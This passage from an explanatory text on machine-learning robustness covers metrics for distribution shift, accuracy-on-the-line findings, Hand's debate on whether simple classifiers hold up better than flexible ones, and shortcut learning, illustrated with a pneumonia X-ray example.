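A technique that raises effective robustness may still not be useful, because it may also lower accuracy everywhere. Suppose an engineer made B by applying a robustness technique to A. Effective robustness rose by 11 points, but accuracy at the second hospital fell by 5 points. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, which is the out-of-distribution accuracy with the technique minus the out-of-distribution accuracy without it. They found a real case in a test that scores a model on the worst of several nearly identical video frames. Models trained to resist adversarial examples (images altered on purpose to cause mistakes)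 had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but the average relative robustness for one common architecture was −8.5 points.

Effective robustness also depends on the choice of reference models. Taori and colleagues used 78 models trained without any special robustness technique on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A different reference set can give a different curve and therefore a different score for the same model.

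### Corruption error

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) built two test sets of deliberately damaged images, CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C. Some kinds of damage are much harder to cope with than others, so a plain average of the error rates would mostly reflect the hard ones. For ImageNet-C, the usual score divides a model's error on each kind of damage by the error of a fixed baseline, the older network AlexNet, and then averages over the kinds:

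```
mean corruption error  =  average over kinds of damage of  (model's error / baseline's error)
```

Suppose the baseline misclassifies 40% of clean images and 60% of foggy ones, and that the accuracies of A and B above are for clean and foggy images. A's normalised error is 25/60 = 0.42 and B's is 30/60 = 0.50, so A looks better. A second version of the measure first subtracts the clean error from the foggy error, for both the model and the baseline. This gives 15/20 = 0.75 for A and 10/20 = 0.50 for B, so B looks better.

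Dividing by the baseline's error also gives more weight to improvements on corruptions where the baseline makes fewer errors. If the baseline misclassifies 20% of brightened images and 80% of noisy ones, reducing a classifier's error by four percentage points lowers its normalised error by 0.20 on brightened images but only 0.05 on noisy ones.

### Groups, probabilities and seeds

Average accuracy can hide a group of patients for whom the classifier works badly. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026), for example, reports it next to average accuracy, with one group for each combination of class and environment. In the earlier example of patients X-rayed standing or in bed, overall accuracy fell from 93% to 83% between the two hospitals,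 but worst-group accuracy was 75% at both. If accuracy within each group stays the same, changing the mix of groups cannot bring overall accuracy below worst-group accuracy.

Worst-group accuracy covers only the groups that someone has defined and recorded. Small groups also give noisy estimates. For a group of 40 patients and a true accuracy of 75%, the standard error is about 7 percentage points. The lowest of several noisy estimates tends to fall below the true worst-group accuracy.

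Unlike the measures above, expected calibration error uses the classifier's probabilities. It sorts the test patients into bins by predicted probability, takes the gap in each bin between the average prediction and the observed frequency, and averages the gaps, weighted by bin size. In the earlier example of label shift, the gap for patients with the shadow is 32 percentage points at the second hospital (31% predicted, 63% observed). A low calibration error doesn't guarantee that a classifier is useful. A classifier that gives every patient the overall rate of pneumonia has no calibration error, but it can't tell patients apart.

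Log loss is the average cross-entropy over the test patients. It penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Giving the true class a probability of 0.001 produces a loss of 6.9, about the same as the total for ten patients whose true class gets 0.5. Log loss depends on both how well the classifier separates the classes and how well calibrated it is, so the score alone doesn't show which of these got worse after a shift. Making an overconfident model's probabilities less extreme can improve its log loss without changing any of its decisions.

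Retraining the same model with a different seed may also change any of these numbers, so a careful study reports the spread over several runs. But a small spread in accuracy doesn't imply low variance. Two networks that are each right for 80% of patients might make the same mistakes, or they might misclassify completely different patients and so disagree about 40% of them.

### The main test sets

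Most of the evidence on robustness comes from a handful of public test sets, and they contain rather different kinds of shift.

CIFAR-10 is a collection of small images in ten classes. CIFAR-10-C applies 19 kinds of damage (some studies use only 15) to its test images, including noise, blur and simulated fog, and ImageNet-C does much the same to ImageNet. The correct label doesn't change as long as the object is still recognizable, so this is close to a pure covariate shift, and researchers can control its severity. However, Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions and found that robustness to artificial damage was at most weakly predictive of robustness to natural shifts.

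ImageNetV2 measures robustness with new photographs that have not been artificially damaged. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, repeated the procedure behind the original ImageNet test images as closely as they could. They took photographs from the same website and a similar period, had paid workers check them against the same instructions, and selected 10,000. They also repeated the CIFAR-10 procedure to collect 2,000 images. Classifiers were still 11 to 14 points less accurate on the new ImageNet images than on the originals, and 3 to 15 points less accurate on the new CIFAR-10 images.

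The reason seems to lie in how they selected the images. Recht and colleagues made three versions of the new ImageNet test set, which differ in how often the workers had picked an image as an example of its class:

| Version | Average share of workers who picked the image | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original test set | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Only images with a share of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
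| The most often picked images | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

All three contain correctly labelled photographs from the same source. Somewhat puzzlingly, the first version is much harder than the original test set, whose images had a share of 0.71. One possible explanation is noise, since each share may come from as few as ten workers, and some of the new images may have got into the test set because they scored high by chance.

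WILDS is a collection of datasets with shifts from real applications. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) describes three of them. Camelyon17 has tissue images from several hospitals, and the task is to detect tumours in images from a new hospital, where the staining and imaging differ. iWildCam has photographs of animals from automatic cameras, and the test photographs come from cameras in new places. FMoW has satellite images from 2002 to 2013 for training and from 2016 to 2018 for testing, and its score is the accuracy in the region where the classifier does worst. TableShift covers data in tables, such as survey answers and medical records, where the shift may be a new region, year or type of institution. These datasets mix covariate shift with changes in the frequencies of classes and groups, and possibly in what the labels mean. They are more realistic than damaged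 images, but the cause of an error is harder to identify.

The older image tests reveal less about robustness to shift in models from 2025 and 2026 than in earlier ones. A model trained on billions of web images has almost certainly seen fog, blur and compression damage, so ImageNet-C is hardly out-of-distribution for it. The test images have also been public for years and may be in its training data. Both corruption sets and ImageNetV2 are still good for controlled comparisons between models trained only on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. Camelyon17 and TableShift are probably more informative about new models, since a new hospital's staining or record-keeping is less likely to be common on the web.

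Models also seem to have room for improvement on tests for shortcut features. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) collects mistakes caused by such features into a benchmark, and the best vision-language model (a model that takes both images and text) scored 37.9% on it. Newer models may well do better.

### Does in-distribution accuracy predict out-of-distribution accuracy?

The new test sets of Recht and colleagues lowered every model's accuracy but hardly changed the ranking. The best CIFAR-10 model fell from 98.4% to 95.5% and was still the best, while an older method fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. Straight lines fit the results well, with all figures in percent:

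```
CIFAR-10:   new accuracy  =  1.69 × old accuracy  −  72.7
ImageNet:   new accuracy  =  1.11 × old accuracy  −  20.2
```

The 95% confidence intervals for the slopes are 1.63 to 1.76 and 1.07 to 1.19. (For models A and B, the CIFAR-10 line would predict 79.4% and 62.5%, so the reference curve in the example is realistic.)

The slopes show that gains on the old images led to larger gains on the new ones. If almost ten years of tuning models on the old test sets had inflated the scores of later models, the gains on the new images would have been smaller than those on the old. Recht and colleagues can't exclude that tuning accounts for about the same number of points in every model's drop, but a shift in the images is the more likely cause.

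Miller and colleagues then checked how general the pattern is, with more than 3,000 trained models. They put both accuracies on a probit scale, which replaces an accuracy by the point on the standard normal curve that has this share of the area to its left. This stretches out differences near 0% and 100% and makes the lines straighter. R² is the share of the variation in one accuracy that a straight line in the other accounts for:

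| Training data and shifted test | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, second set of new images | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10, fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet, ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| FMoW, later years and worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| iWildCam, new cameras, models pretrained on ImageNet | 66 | 0.881 |
| iWildCam, new cameras, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

On CIFAR-10, changing a model's size, regularisation, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line but not off it. Pretraining on other data sometimes moved models off the line, as on iWildCam. In Taori and colleagues' study, too, the main models above the line on natural shifts had trained on much more data. But among accurate models, the largest gain the study lists on new ImageNet-style test sets was only 2.1 points. One model trained on 300 million images was slightly below the line.

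Slopes on the probit scale aren't comparable with those of Recht and colleagues. For Recht and colleagues' new CIFAR-10 images, *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) reports a probit slope of 0.842 and an intercept of −0.216. On that line, a model with 80% accuracy before the shift has 69% after it, and one with 90% has 81%. A 10-point gain before the shift corresponds to a gain of about 12 points after it, even though the probit slope is below 1.

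Why should there be a line at all? Recht and colleagues offer a toy model. Every image has a difficulty, every classifier has a skill s, and the chance of a correct answer is Φ(s − difficulty), where Φ is the area under the standard normal curve to the left of a value. If difficulty is normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², then:

```
accuracy  =  Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) )
```

On the probit scale, accuracy is then a linear function of skill on any test set, so plotting classifiers' accuracy on the new test set against their accuracy on the old one gives a straight line. Its slope is √(σ₁² + 1) / √(σ₂² + 1), where σ₁² and σ₂² are the variances of image difficulty in the old and new test sets, so the slope is below 1 when the new images vary more in difficulty. The model is weakest in assuming that a single number describes how good a classifier is. If two classifiers rely on different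 features, one may be better before the shift and the other after it.

### Where the line breaks

Miller and colleagues also found exceptions to the linear trend. On CIFAR-10 images with random noise added independently to each pixel, R² was only 0.44. When they gave the noise the same correlations between pixels as the images have, R² rose to 0.93, as they had expected from a simple theoretical model. On Camelyon17 there was no clear line. Models with 95% in-distribution accuracy scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% at the new hospital. The variation remained wide after they averaged each model's accuracy over ten training runs, so random seeds weren't the only cause.

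In these cases in-distribution accuracy is uninformative. It can also be misleading, according to *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022). Teney and colleagues took ten networks for Camelyon17 with different pretraining seeds, froze all but the last layer, and retrained that layer with ten further seeds for between 1 and 10 passes through the data. For nearly all ten networks, the versions with higher in-distribution accuracy tended to be less accurate at the new hospital, though the differences in in-distribution accuracy were small. The pattern became obvious only when they added versions trained with a penalty for relying on the same features as one another. Among these, out-of-distribution accuracy first rose with in-distribution accuracy and then fell.

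They also showed how easy this is to miss. When they kept only the versions with ten passes and plotted all ten networks together, the inverse pattern disappeared. Earlier studies had mostly made a similar comparison, between finished models with different architectures. Teney and colleagues also found inverse patterns on four of five further datasets, this time with standard training methods. So even where accuracy on the line holds across a wide range of models, it may be a mistake to use in-distribution accuracy to choose among several good ones or to decide when to stop training.

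Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, produced an inverse correlation on purpose. They made a version of FMoW in which the region of the world helps to predict the label, added label noise with probability 0.5, and trained more than 400 networks. Among networks that fit every noisy label, higher in-distribution accuracy went with lower out-of-distribution accuracy. Without label noise the correlation was positive, and it was also positive, though weaker, among networks that did not fit all the noisy labels. Noise at this level is extreme, so the experiment shows that the reversal can happen and says little about how often it does. (Why shortcut features and noisy labels have this effect is a separate question.)

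A tight rising line probably also means that the benchmark is a poor test of whether a method removes shortcut features, though it may be useful for other purposes. If relying on those features greatly reduced accuracy after the shift, some models with high in-distribution accuracy should fall well below the line. Salaudeen and colleagues (2025) call such benchmarks misspecified. The lines are good evidence about shifts like those in the table, but they don't support a general rule that the more accurate model is the safer choice.

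### Estimating bias and variance on shifted data

Accuracy can't show whether a shift has increased bias or variance. For that, a researcher needs several training runs on different data, and Yang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks*, get them by splitting the training set. They divide the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 at random into two halves and train one network on each. For a test input where the networks output f₁ and f₂:

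```
estimated variance                =  ½ (f₁ − f₂)²
estimated squared bias and noise  =  average squared error of the two networks  −  estimated variance
```

(With more than two classes, they add up the squared differences over the classes.) Suppose a patient has pneumonia, and the two networks put the probability of pneumonia at 0.7 and 0.5. The estimated variance is 0.02. The squared errors are 0.09 and 0.25, which average 0.17. Subtracting the variance leaves 0.15 for squared bias and noise together. One patient is too little data, so the researcher averages over the whole test set, and Yang and colleagues also average over three random splits.

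To study a shift, they run the same networks on shifted inputs. No retraining is necessary, and the variance doesn't even require labels, since only the two outputs enter the formula. (On CIFAR-10-C, Yang and colleagues attribute most of the added error to bias.)

For squared error, the variance estimate is right on average, but only for networks trained on half the data. The balance between bias and variance can depend heavily on the number of examples, as the polynomial example showed. If the two networks have different seeds, the estimate also combines sampling variance and seed variance. The noise stays in the bias term because the test set has only one label per image. A shift that makes images harder to recognize even in principle will therefore look like added bias, as will any concept shift.

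Yang and colleagues checked the precision of their estimates by repeating the procedure on two separate parts of the data. The results differed by 0.6% for bias and 3% for variance. For cross-entropy, they had no estimator that is right on average, and the one they used overestimates bias and underestimates variance when there are few splits.

A similar shortcut works for right-or-wrong decisions. Under Kohavi and Wolpert's definition, the variance at an input is half the probability that two independent training runs disagree about it. Two networks drawn at random with replacement from the four in the first table disagree with probability 0.375, and half of that is the 0.1875 calculated earlier.

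### Estimating accuracy without labels

Labels from a new hospital are expensive, while unlabelled X-rays are usually easy to get. Baek and colleagues found that agreement between networks can sometimes take the place of labels. The agreement of two networks is the share of inputs for which they predict the same class. On shifts where the accuracies of many networks lie on a line, the agreements of pairs of networks do too, and the two lines have nearly the same slope and intercept. This gives a simple procedure:

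1. Measure how often each pair of networks agrees on in-distribution data and on unlabelled shifted data.
2. Put these agreements on the probit scale and fit a line.
3. Use this line to convert a network's in-distribution accuracy into a prediction of its accuracy after the shift.

For the new CIFAR-10 images, the agreement line has a slope of 0.857 and an intercept of −0.205. For a network with 90% in-distribution accuracy, it predicts 81.4% accuracy on the new images, compared with 80.6% from the line fitted to actual accuracies.

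Baek and colleagues also refined the method to use each network's own agreements with the others. The refined version's average error was 1.1 points on these images, 2.1 on ImageNetV2 and 1.3 on FMoW, but 3.9 on a second set of new CIFAR-10 images. On Camelyon17 and iWildCam, where the linear trend is weak, the error was about 5 points, which is still better than most of the alternatives they tried. The agreements don't lie on a line there either (R² was 0.23 on Camelyon17), so an engineer can detect the problem by checking the agreements before trusting the prediction.

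The method needs several networks, although saved versions from a single training run can be enough. With these, the average error was 2.2 points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 3.6 on ImageNetV2. The method doesn't work for other kinds of model, such as random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers, because their agreement lines don't match their accuracy lines. The study found no explanation for why neural networks are different.

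Agreement can't detect a pure concept shift. If the second hospital has the same kinds of patients but a stricter definition of pneumonia, every network gives the same outputs as before, and so does the procedure.

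## Do simple classifiers hold up better than flexible ones?

In the previous section, the tight lines show that the most accurate classifier before a shift was usually the most accurate after it too. This suggests that simple classifiers don't hold up better than flexible ones, although practitioners in credit scoring, where a classifier predicts which borrowers will default, expect them to and prefer simple models.

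"Holding up better" can mean losing less accuracy or being more accurate after the shift. The two measures can rank classifiers differently, as models A and B showed, and many studies rank them by how much accuracy they lose.

### Hand's argument

Hand (2006), in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, argued that much of the apparent advantage of sophisticated classifiers disappears in practice. His first premise is that simple methods already achieve most of the accuracy available. On ten randomly chosen public datasets, he compared linear discriminant analysis, a method from 1936 that separates classes by a weighted sum of the measurements, with the best result he could find in the literature. The linear method achieved between 85% and 100% of the best method's reduction in error relative to always guessing the most common class. On the Segmentation dataset, for example,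 guessing gave an error of 76%, the linear method 8.3% and the best method 1.4%, so the linear method achieved 91% of the reduction.

Hand also gives a regression example of diminishing returns. Suppose every predictor has correlation τ with the outcome and correlation ρ with every other predictor. His formula then simplifies to:

```
share of variance explained by d predictors  =  d τ² / (1 + (d − 1) ρ)
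```

If both correlations are 0.5, one predictor explains 25% of the variance, two explain 33% and three explain 37.5%. Adding more predictors never brings the total above 50%.

His second premise is that the data a classifier is used on often don't come from the distribution it was trained on. The third is that large features of a distribution are more likely to persist than small ones. A flexible classifier gets its extra accuracy from the small features, so it can lose more accuracy when the distribution changes.

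Hand's main evidence for this comes from 92,258 personal loans that a UK bank made between 1993 and 1997. He trained a linear discriminant and a decision tree on 2,500 of the first 5,000 customers, then applied both to later customers in order. His measure of error gave defaulters and good customers equal total weight. The tree was better at first, but its lead began to fade around the 40,000th customer. The loans ran for two years, so by the time the bank knew which of its first 5,000 customers had repaid, it would have been dealing with roughly its 40,000th. The tree's lead would therefore have been fading when the bank first used it.

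This result supports the claim that the tree degraded more. Hand reports only that the tree's advantage shrank, not that the linear rule became more accurate. The result also comes from a single comparison on one bank's customers.

Hand extends the argument to labels. If a bank defines default as three months of missed payments and later changes this to four, a model that fits the old definition very closely has fitted something the bank no longer wants to predict. If instead a tenth of the labels in each class are wrong, a true probability of 0.9 looks like 0.82. The probability still crosses one half at the same boundary, but it changes less steeply around it. Hand concludes that the estimated boundary will vary more between samples and that a simpler model is then safer.

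Hand allows an exception when the inputs include everything relevant to the class and the model family contains the true relation. Selecting people by their inputs alone then does no harm. The quadratic in the polynomial example met both conditions, but Hand doubts that anyone could confidently claim that a real problem does.

### The replies

Friedman's *Comment* (2006), one of four published with the article, accepted the premises but rejected the conclusion. He pointed out that in more than half of the ten datasets in Hand's table, the linear method's error rate was at least 45% higher than the best method's, and on Segmentation it was nearly six times as high. A zip code reader that makes twice as many errors costs the post office twice as much in misdirected mail, whatever share of the possible improvement it has achieved.

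Friedman's more important objection was that almost every modern method has a setting for regularisation, which limits how closely the method fits the training data, so an engineer can make it as simple as necessary. An old method fixes the amount of regularisation in advance, and there is no reason to think that amount is right. When there are more predictors than examples, ordinary logistic regression and linear discriminant analysis regularise too little and fail completely. Friedman agreed that population change matters for tuning. Cross-validation (repeatedly holding out part of the training data as a test set) assumes that future data will look the same, so he advised regularising more heavily than the level that scores best in cross-validation.

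In *Comment*, Stine (2006) wanted more real examples of complex models failing. He showed that an artificial example can easily favour complex models by constructing four equally useful predictors, where one explains 3% of the variance, two explain 11%, three 24% and all four 100%. He had encountered drift himself with a classifier that predicted which job applicants would succeed. It took two years to find out who had succeeded, and by then the economy and the applicants had changed. The company had also redesigned its application form around the questions the model used. The model disappointed, but Stine doubted that any model would have coped, so the case is evidence that drift matters, but not that simple models handle it better.

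Holte (2006), in *Elaboration on Two Points*, gave further evidence on diminishing returns from decision trees with one or two levels of questions. The first level improved accuracy more than the second in most of 15 datasets, but the second added more in four. In one of those four, accuracy rose from 52% with no questions to 66% with one level and 87% with two. Holte also pointed out that classifiers can still be usefully compared when the class mix changes. He and Drummond had developed plots of a classifier's expected cost for every combination of class frequencies and misclassification costs. On Japanese credit data, the plots for a one-level tree and a full tree cross, so each is better under some conditions, and a bank can see in advance which conditions favor which tree. The plots cover label shift, but Holte left changes within a class to future research.

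The strongest support for Hand came from a practitioner, Gayler (2006), who explained in *Comment* that the oldest data behind a credit model are commonly three years old when a lender starts using it, and the lender may then use it for another three years or more. Simple regression models remained standard, although lenders would profit from even slightly better predictions and researchers regularly propose new methods. Gayler inferred that simple models must have a practical advantage. That seems reasonable, but he mentions other advantages besides stability. For instance, lenders must justify each predictor legally, which is easier when the predictor works on its own than when it matters only in combination with others.

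Hand (2006), in *Rejoinder*, agreed that an engineer can regularise a modern method more heavily. But he argued that someone who doesn't know how much regularisation a future change will require has no reason to expect the modern method to do better than the old one. He also conceded that drift may be more severe in banking than in science and engineering, where Friedman found the newer methods most useful. He said he was in a "Catch-22 situation" when it came to giving examples, because if he showed a simple classifier beating a complex one under drift, critics could reply that a more elaborate model designed for that drift would have won.

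### How much of the fine structure has to disappear?

A small calculation shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose a flexible model's prediction equals a simple model's prediction plus a correction. Before the shift the correction captures real structure that the simple model misses. Choose units in which this structure has an average square of 1, and suppose that estimating it adds a variance of 0.2. After the shift the same structure is a times as strong. Leaving out the noise and any error that the two models share, the expected squared errors are:

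```
simple model                            =  a²
flexible model                          =  (1 − a)²  +  0.2
flexible model, correction halved       =  (a − ½)²  +  0.05
```

| Strength of the structure after the shift (a) | Simple | Flexible | Correction halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.76 | 0.11 |
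| 0 (it disappears) | 0.00 | 1.20 | 0.30 |

The flexible model is more accurate than the simple one as long as a is above 0.6. At a = 0.75, the flexible model's error has risen and the simple model's has fallen, but the flexible model is still more accurate. Hand's loan data show a similar narrowing of the gap in accuracy.

Halving the correction is a crude form of the extra regularisation that Friedman recommended, and it gives the lowest error of the three for any a between 0.3 and 0.9. A rough guess therefore does well over a wide range, which weakens Hand's objection that nobody knows the right amount of regularisation. Credit scorers seem to have found this out too. According to Gayler, they may deliberately limit the influence of a combination of predictors that an automatic search has found. He also suggests fitting a linear discriminant first and then a tree to what it leaves unexplained.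 The tree's correction would still need to be reduced, because adding it in full gives the flexible model in the table.

This argument assumes that fine structure tends to weaken. If it is as likely to strengthen as to weaken, so that a averages 1, the change adds the same expected error to all three models and the flexible one stays ahead. Friedman's advice needs a similar assumption. In the earlier ridge regression results, the best penalty after a shift was sometimes unchanged and sometimes smaller.

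### Head-to-head comparisons

Two years after Hand's article, Alaiz-Rodríguez and Japkowicz tested the hypothesis that simple classifiers are more robust in *Assessing the Impact of Changing Environments on Classifier Performance* (2008). They generated artificial but realistic datasets with changes they could control. A changed environment can be easier or harder to classify than the original, so a raw drop in accuracy may mislead. They designed a measure that accounts for this.

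When the population drifted mildly, the simple classifiers deteriorated more than the complex ones. When it drifted severely or the class definitions changed, all the classifiers deteriorated by about the same amount. The complex classifiers remained more accurate in every case. These results contradict Hand on both meanings of "holding up better", at least for the kinds of change in the generated data.

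In *Robustness of Classifiers to Changing Environments*, Abbasian, Drummond and colleagues (2010) changed how well individual attributes predict the class in real datasets. They trained eight kinds of classifier on unaltered data, then replaced the values of one important attribute in 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the test examples. Categorical values became different ones chosen at random, and numbers became random draws between the attribute's minimum and maximum. Because the labels stayed the same, this changed the relation between the recorded attributes and the label, which is a concept shift.

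Averaged over five datasets and all levels of replacement, accuracy fell by the following amounts:

| Classifier | Average drop, percentage points |
|---|---|
| k-nearest-neighbour | 5.2 |
| Neural network | 8.8 |
| AdaBoost (an ensemble whose members concentrate on earlier members' mistakes) | 11.1 |
| Random forest (an ensemble of randomised decision trees) | 12.6 |
| Bagging (an ensemble trained on resamples of the data) | 14.1 |
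| Naive Bayes | 14.2 |
| Logistic regression | 16.4 |
| Single decision tree | 19.1 |

The order of the classifiers in the table doesn't follow their flexibility. Nearest-neighbour classifiers and decision trees are both flexible but are at opposite ends, and the two simplest methods are near the bottom. Abbasian and colleagues suggest that a classifier is more robust when it relies on many attributes, because the others can compensate if one becomes useless. This fits the result for the single tree, which often uses only a few attributes, but doesn't explain the results for naive Bayes and logistic regression, which use all of them.

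The way they altered the data may partly explain this. The attribute that mattered most in Adult, a census dataset, is number 11, which is capital gain in the standard version. It is zero for most people but has a very high maximum, so a random draw from its range usually gives someone a large capital gain. Logistic regression then adds a large term to that person's score, and a tree may classify the person as high-income on that value alone. Logistic regression fell from 83.5% to 57.1% on this test and the tree from 82.6% to 53.2%, while nearest-neighbour stayed at about 80%. This is a severe test of how classifiers handle extreme values, and gradual changes in a population may not have the same effect.

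The classifiers also started from very different accuracies. Subtracting the average drops from the original accuracies shows that the smallest drop and the highest final accuracy often belong to different classifiers:

| Dataset | Smallest drop | Most accurate afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | Nearest-neighbour, 80.7% to 80.4% | Nearest-neighbour |
| Letter | AdaBoost, 6.9% to 6.7% | Random forest, 80.5% to 71.7% |
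| Nursery | Nearest-neighbour, 87.9% to 74.9% | Neural network, 91.7% to 77.3% |
| Connect-4 | Nearest-neighbour, 78.1% to 76.3% | Neural network, 82.0% to 76.9% |
| Vote | Nearest-neighbour, 92.2% to 89.9% | Nearest-neighbour |

AdaBoost had learned almost nothing on Letter, which has 26 classes, so its accuracy could hardly fall. On Nursery and Connect-4, the neural network lost more percentage points of accuracy than nearest-neighbour but was still slightly more accurate after the change. On Vote there was a real reversal, as nearest-neighbour and naive Bayes went from having two of the three lowest accuracies on the original data to having the two highest after the change.

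### Two dimensions and four

Bayram and Ahmed (2023), in *A Domain-Region Based Evaluation of ML Performance Robustness to Covariate Shift*, studied pure covariate shift with artificial data. They drew 20,000 training inputs from a standard normal distribution, then moved, stretched and rotated that distribution to produce test inputs. They tested five classifiers from a standard software library at its default settings. All five received the same inputs, so the choice of features can't explain the differences between them, but the lack of tuning may.

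The results below are for all three changes combined. Gaussian naive Bayes assumes that each measurement is normally distributed within a class.

| Accuracy before and after the shift | Logistic regression | Gaussian naive Bayes | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two inputs, classes in alternating bands | 82% → 53% | 77% → 50% | 99.6% → 97.5% |
| Four inputs, one nearly flat boundary | 97.0% → 96.7% | 96.9% → 94.5% | 97.6% → 93.0% |
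| Four inputs, classes in alternating bands | 50% → 50% | 50% → 50% | 92% → 65% |

In the first row, the random forest is better on every measure. The other two methods in the study, nearest-neighbour and a support vector machine (which can draw curved boundaries), each lost over a quarter of their accuracy on this test, so flexibility alone didn't prevent a large drop. In the last row, the two simple methods have the smallest drops only because they were no better than guessing to begin with. Nearest-neighbour fell from 90% to 67% there and ended up slightly more accurate than the forest.

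The middle row is the clearest case for a simple classifier. The forest was slightly more accurate than logistic regression before the shift and less accurate after it.

Bayram and Ahmed suggest that the forest did worse with four inputs because each split in a tree considers only some of them, by default the square root of their number. But that means one input out of two in the first case and two out of four in the second, which is half each time. The shape of the boundaries seems a better explanation. With two inputs, x₁ and x₂, the class in the first row depends on the sign of this expression:

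```
sin( min(0, x₁) + 2x₂ )
```

When x₁ is positive, the first term is zero and the class depends on x₂ alone, so the boundaries are horizontal lines. The shift moves about 98% of the test inputs to positive values of x₁. Decision trees split on one variable at a time, so they can represent horizontal lines exactly and extend them as far right as necessary. With four inputs the boundaries are slanted, and a tree has to approximate them with steps that are accurate only where it has training data. Logistic regression can represent a flat slanted boundary, so it extrapolates almost perfectly in the middle row.

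As in the polynomial example, the classifier whose assumptions fit the true relation extrapolates best, whether it is simple or flexible. The four-dimensional results give reason for caution about Clemens-Sewall and O'Reilly's claim that ensembles are robust to covariate shift, for which they cite the small losses of random forests on two-dimensional data.

Bayram and Ahmed also measured accuracy separately in the region where training inputs are denser than test inputs and the region where they are sparser. In the last row's test, the forest was right 92% of the time in the dense region and 60% in the sparse one. They call this a bias towards the dense region, but the extra error could be bias or variance in the decomposition's sense.

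### Clinical and other tabular data

Simple models do not always hold up better under real drift either. Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017) built seven models to predict which patients at US veterans' hospitals would develop kidney injury, and tested them on the following nine years of admissions, in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*. All seven still ranked patients by risk about as well as before, but the probabilities they predicted became too high. This overprediction grew over time for the regression models but stayed small and stable for the random forest and the neural network.

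Davis and colleagues linked the growing overprediction to changes in how often kidney injury occurred, and the differences between methods to changes in how the predictors related to kidney injury. Hand expected this second kind of change to hurt flexible models most. But the study compared modelling methods that differ in more than bias and variance, and better calibration doesn't necessarily mean fewer wrong decisions.

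Gardner, Popovic and Schmidt (2023), who introduced the TableShift collection of tabular datasets described earlier, found that accuracy before the shift and accuracy after it followed a linear trend across models. Methods designed for robustness could reduce the gap between the two, but they also lowered accuracy before the shift. The size of the gap was strongly related to how much the class frequencies had changed, which is a property of the data, not the classifier.

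Hand's warning about small laboratory gains has held up better than his preference for simple models. In *TabReD*, Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues (2024) collected eight industrial datasets and compared many methods on them, training on earlier data and testing on later data. The methods ranked differently than they did on random splits. Fairly plain neural networks and gradient-boosted trees (ensembles in which each new tree corrects the errors of those before it) did best, and more elaborate neural designs were less effective. So some of the advantages that researchers had measured on random splits didn't carry over to later data, although the best methods were still far more flexible than a linear discriminant.

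## Why can high accuracy on held-out data be fragile?

A held-out test averages a classifier's errors over inputs from the training distribution, so two classifiers that differ only on inputs that are rare there get almost the same score. Suppose two classifiers disagree about 0.1% of the first hospital's patients. Their accuracies there differ by at most 0.1 percentage points, which is less than the standard error of about 0.2 points for a 95% accuracy on 10,000 test patients. If the kind of patient they disagree about makes up half of the second hospital's patients, their accuracies there can differ by up to 50 points.

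The more accurate classifier before a shift is usually still the more accurate one after it. However, *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two ways a high score can mislead. The first is a structural failure, in which the rule that scores best on the training distribution depends on something that changes after the shift. Every training run then produces a classifier with the same defect, which is bias after the shift. The second is underspecification, which means that a training procedure can produce many classifiers with about the same held-out accuracy. If these classifiers behave differently on other data, the result is variance after the shift.

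### When every run learns the same wrong rule

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) describes a pneumonia classifier that did well on X-rays from several hospitals but badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to identify each X-ray's hospital, for example from a metal token on the film, and combined this with how common pneumonia was there. The token is a shortcut feature because it predicts the label in the training data but not at new hospitals.

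Suppose our hospital's classifier uses two yes-or-no features. One is a shadow on the lung, which matches the label for 85% of patients at both hospitals. The other is a marker that the emergency ward puts on its X-rays. At the first hospital, most pneumonia patients come through that ward and few others do, so the marker matches the label for 95% of patients. The second hospital uses the same marker for outpatients, and it matches the label for only 10% of patients there. We assume the classes are equally common and the two features err independently within each class.

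The shadow and the marker conflict for 18.5% of the first hospital's patients, and in these cases the marker is right 77% of the time. The most accurate rule is therefore to follow the marker and ignore the shadow. With enough data, every training run learns this rule, whatever the seed or the sample.

| | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the marker | 95% | 10% |
| Follow the shadow | 85% | 85% |

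The variance of the decisions is zero at both hospitals. In Domingos's terms, the bias at the first hospital is also zero, because following the marker gives the best possible answer. At the second hospital, the best answer is always the opposite of what the marker indicates, so the bias is 1 for every patient. Choosing the rule by held-out accuracy doesn't help, because the marker scores ten points higher on that measure.

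Unlabelled X-rays from the second hospital may not reveal the problem either. A classifier that uses only the marker is 95% confident in its answer for every patient at both hospitals, and its training runs still agree with one another. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) makes a similar point about detectors of out-of-distribution inputs, many of which fail when there is a strong shortcut because the model stays highly confident in its wrong answers.

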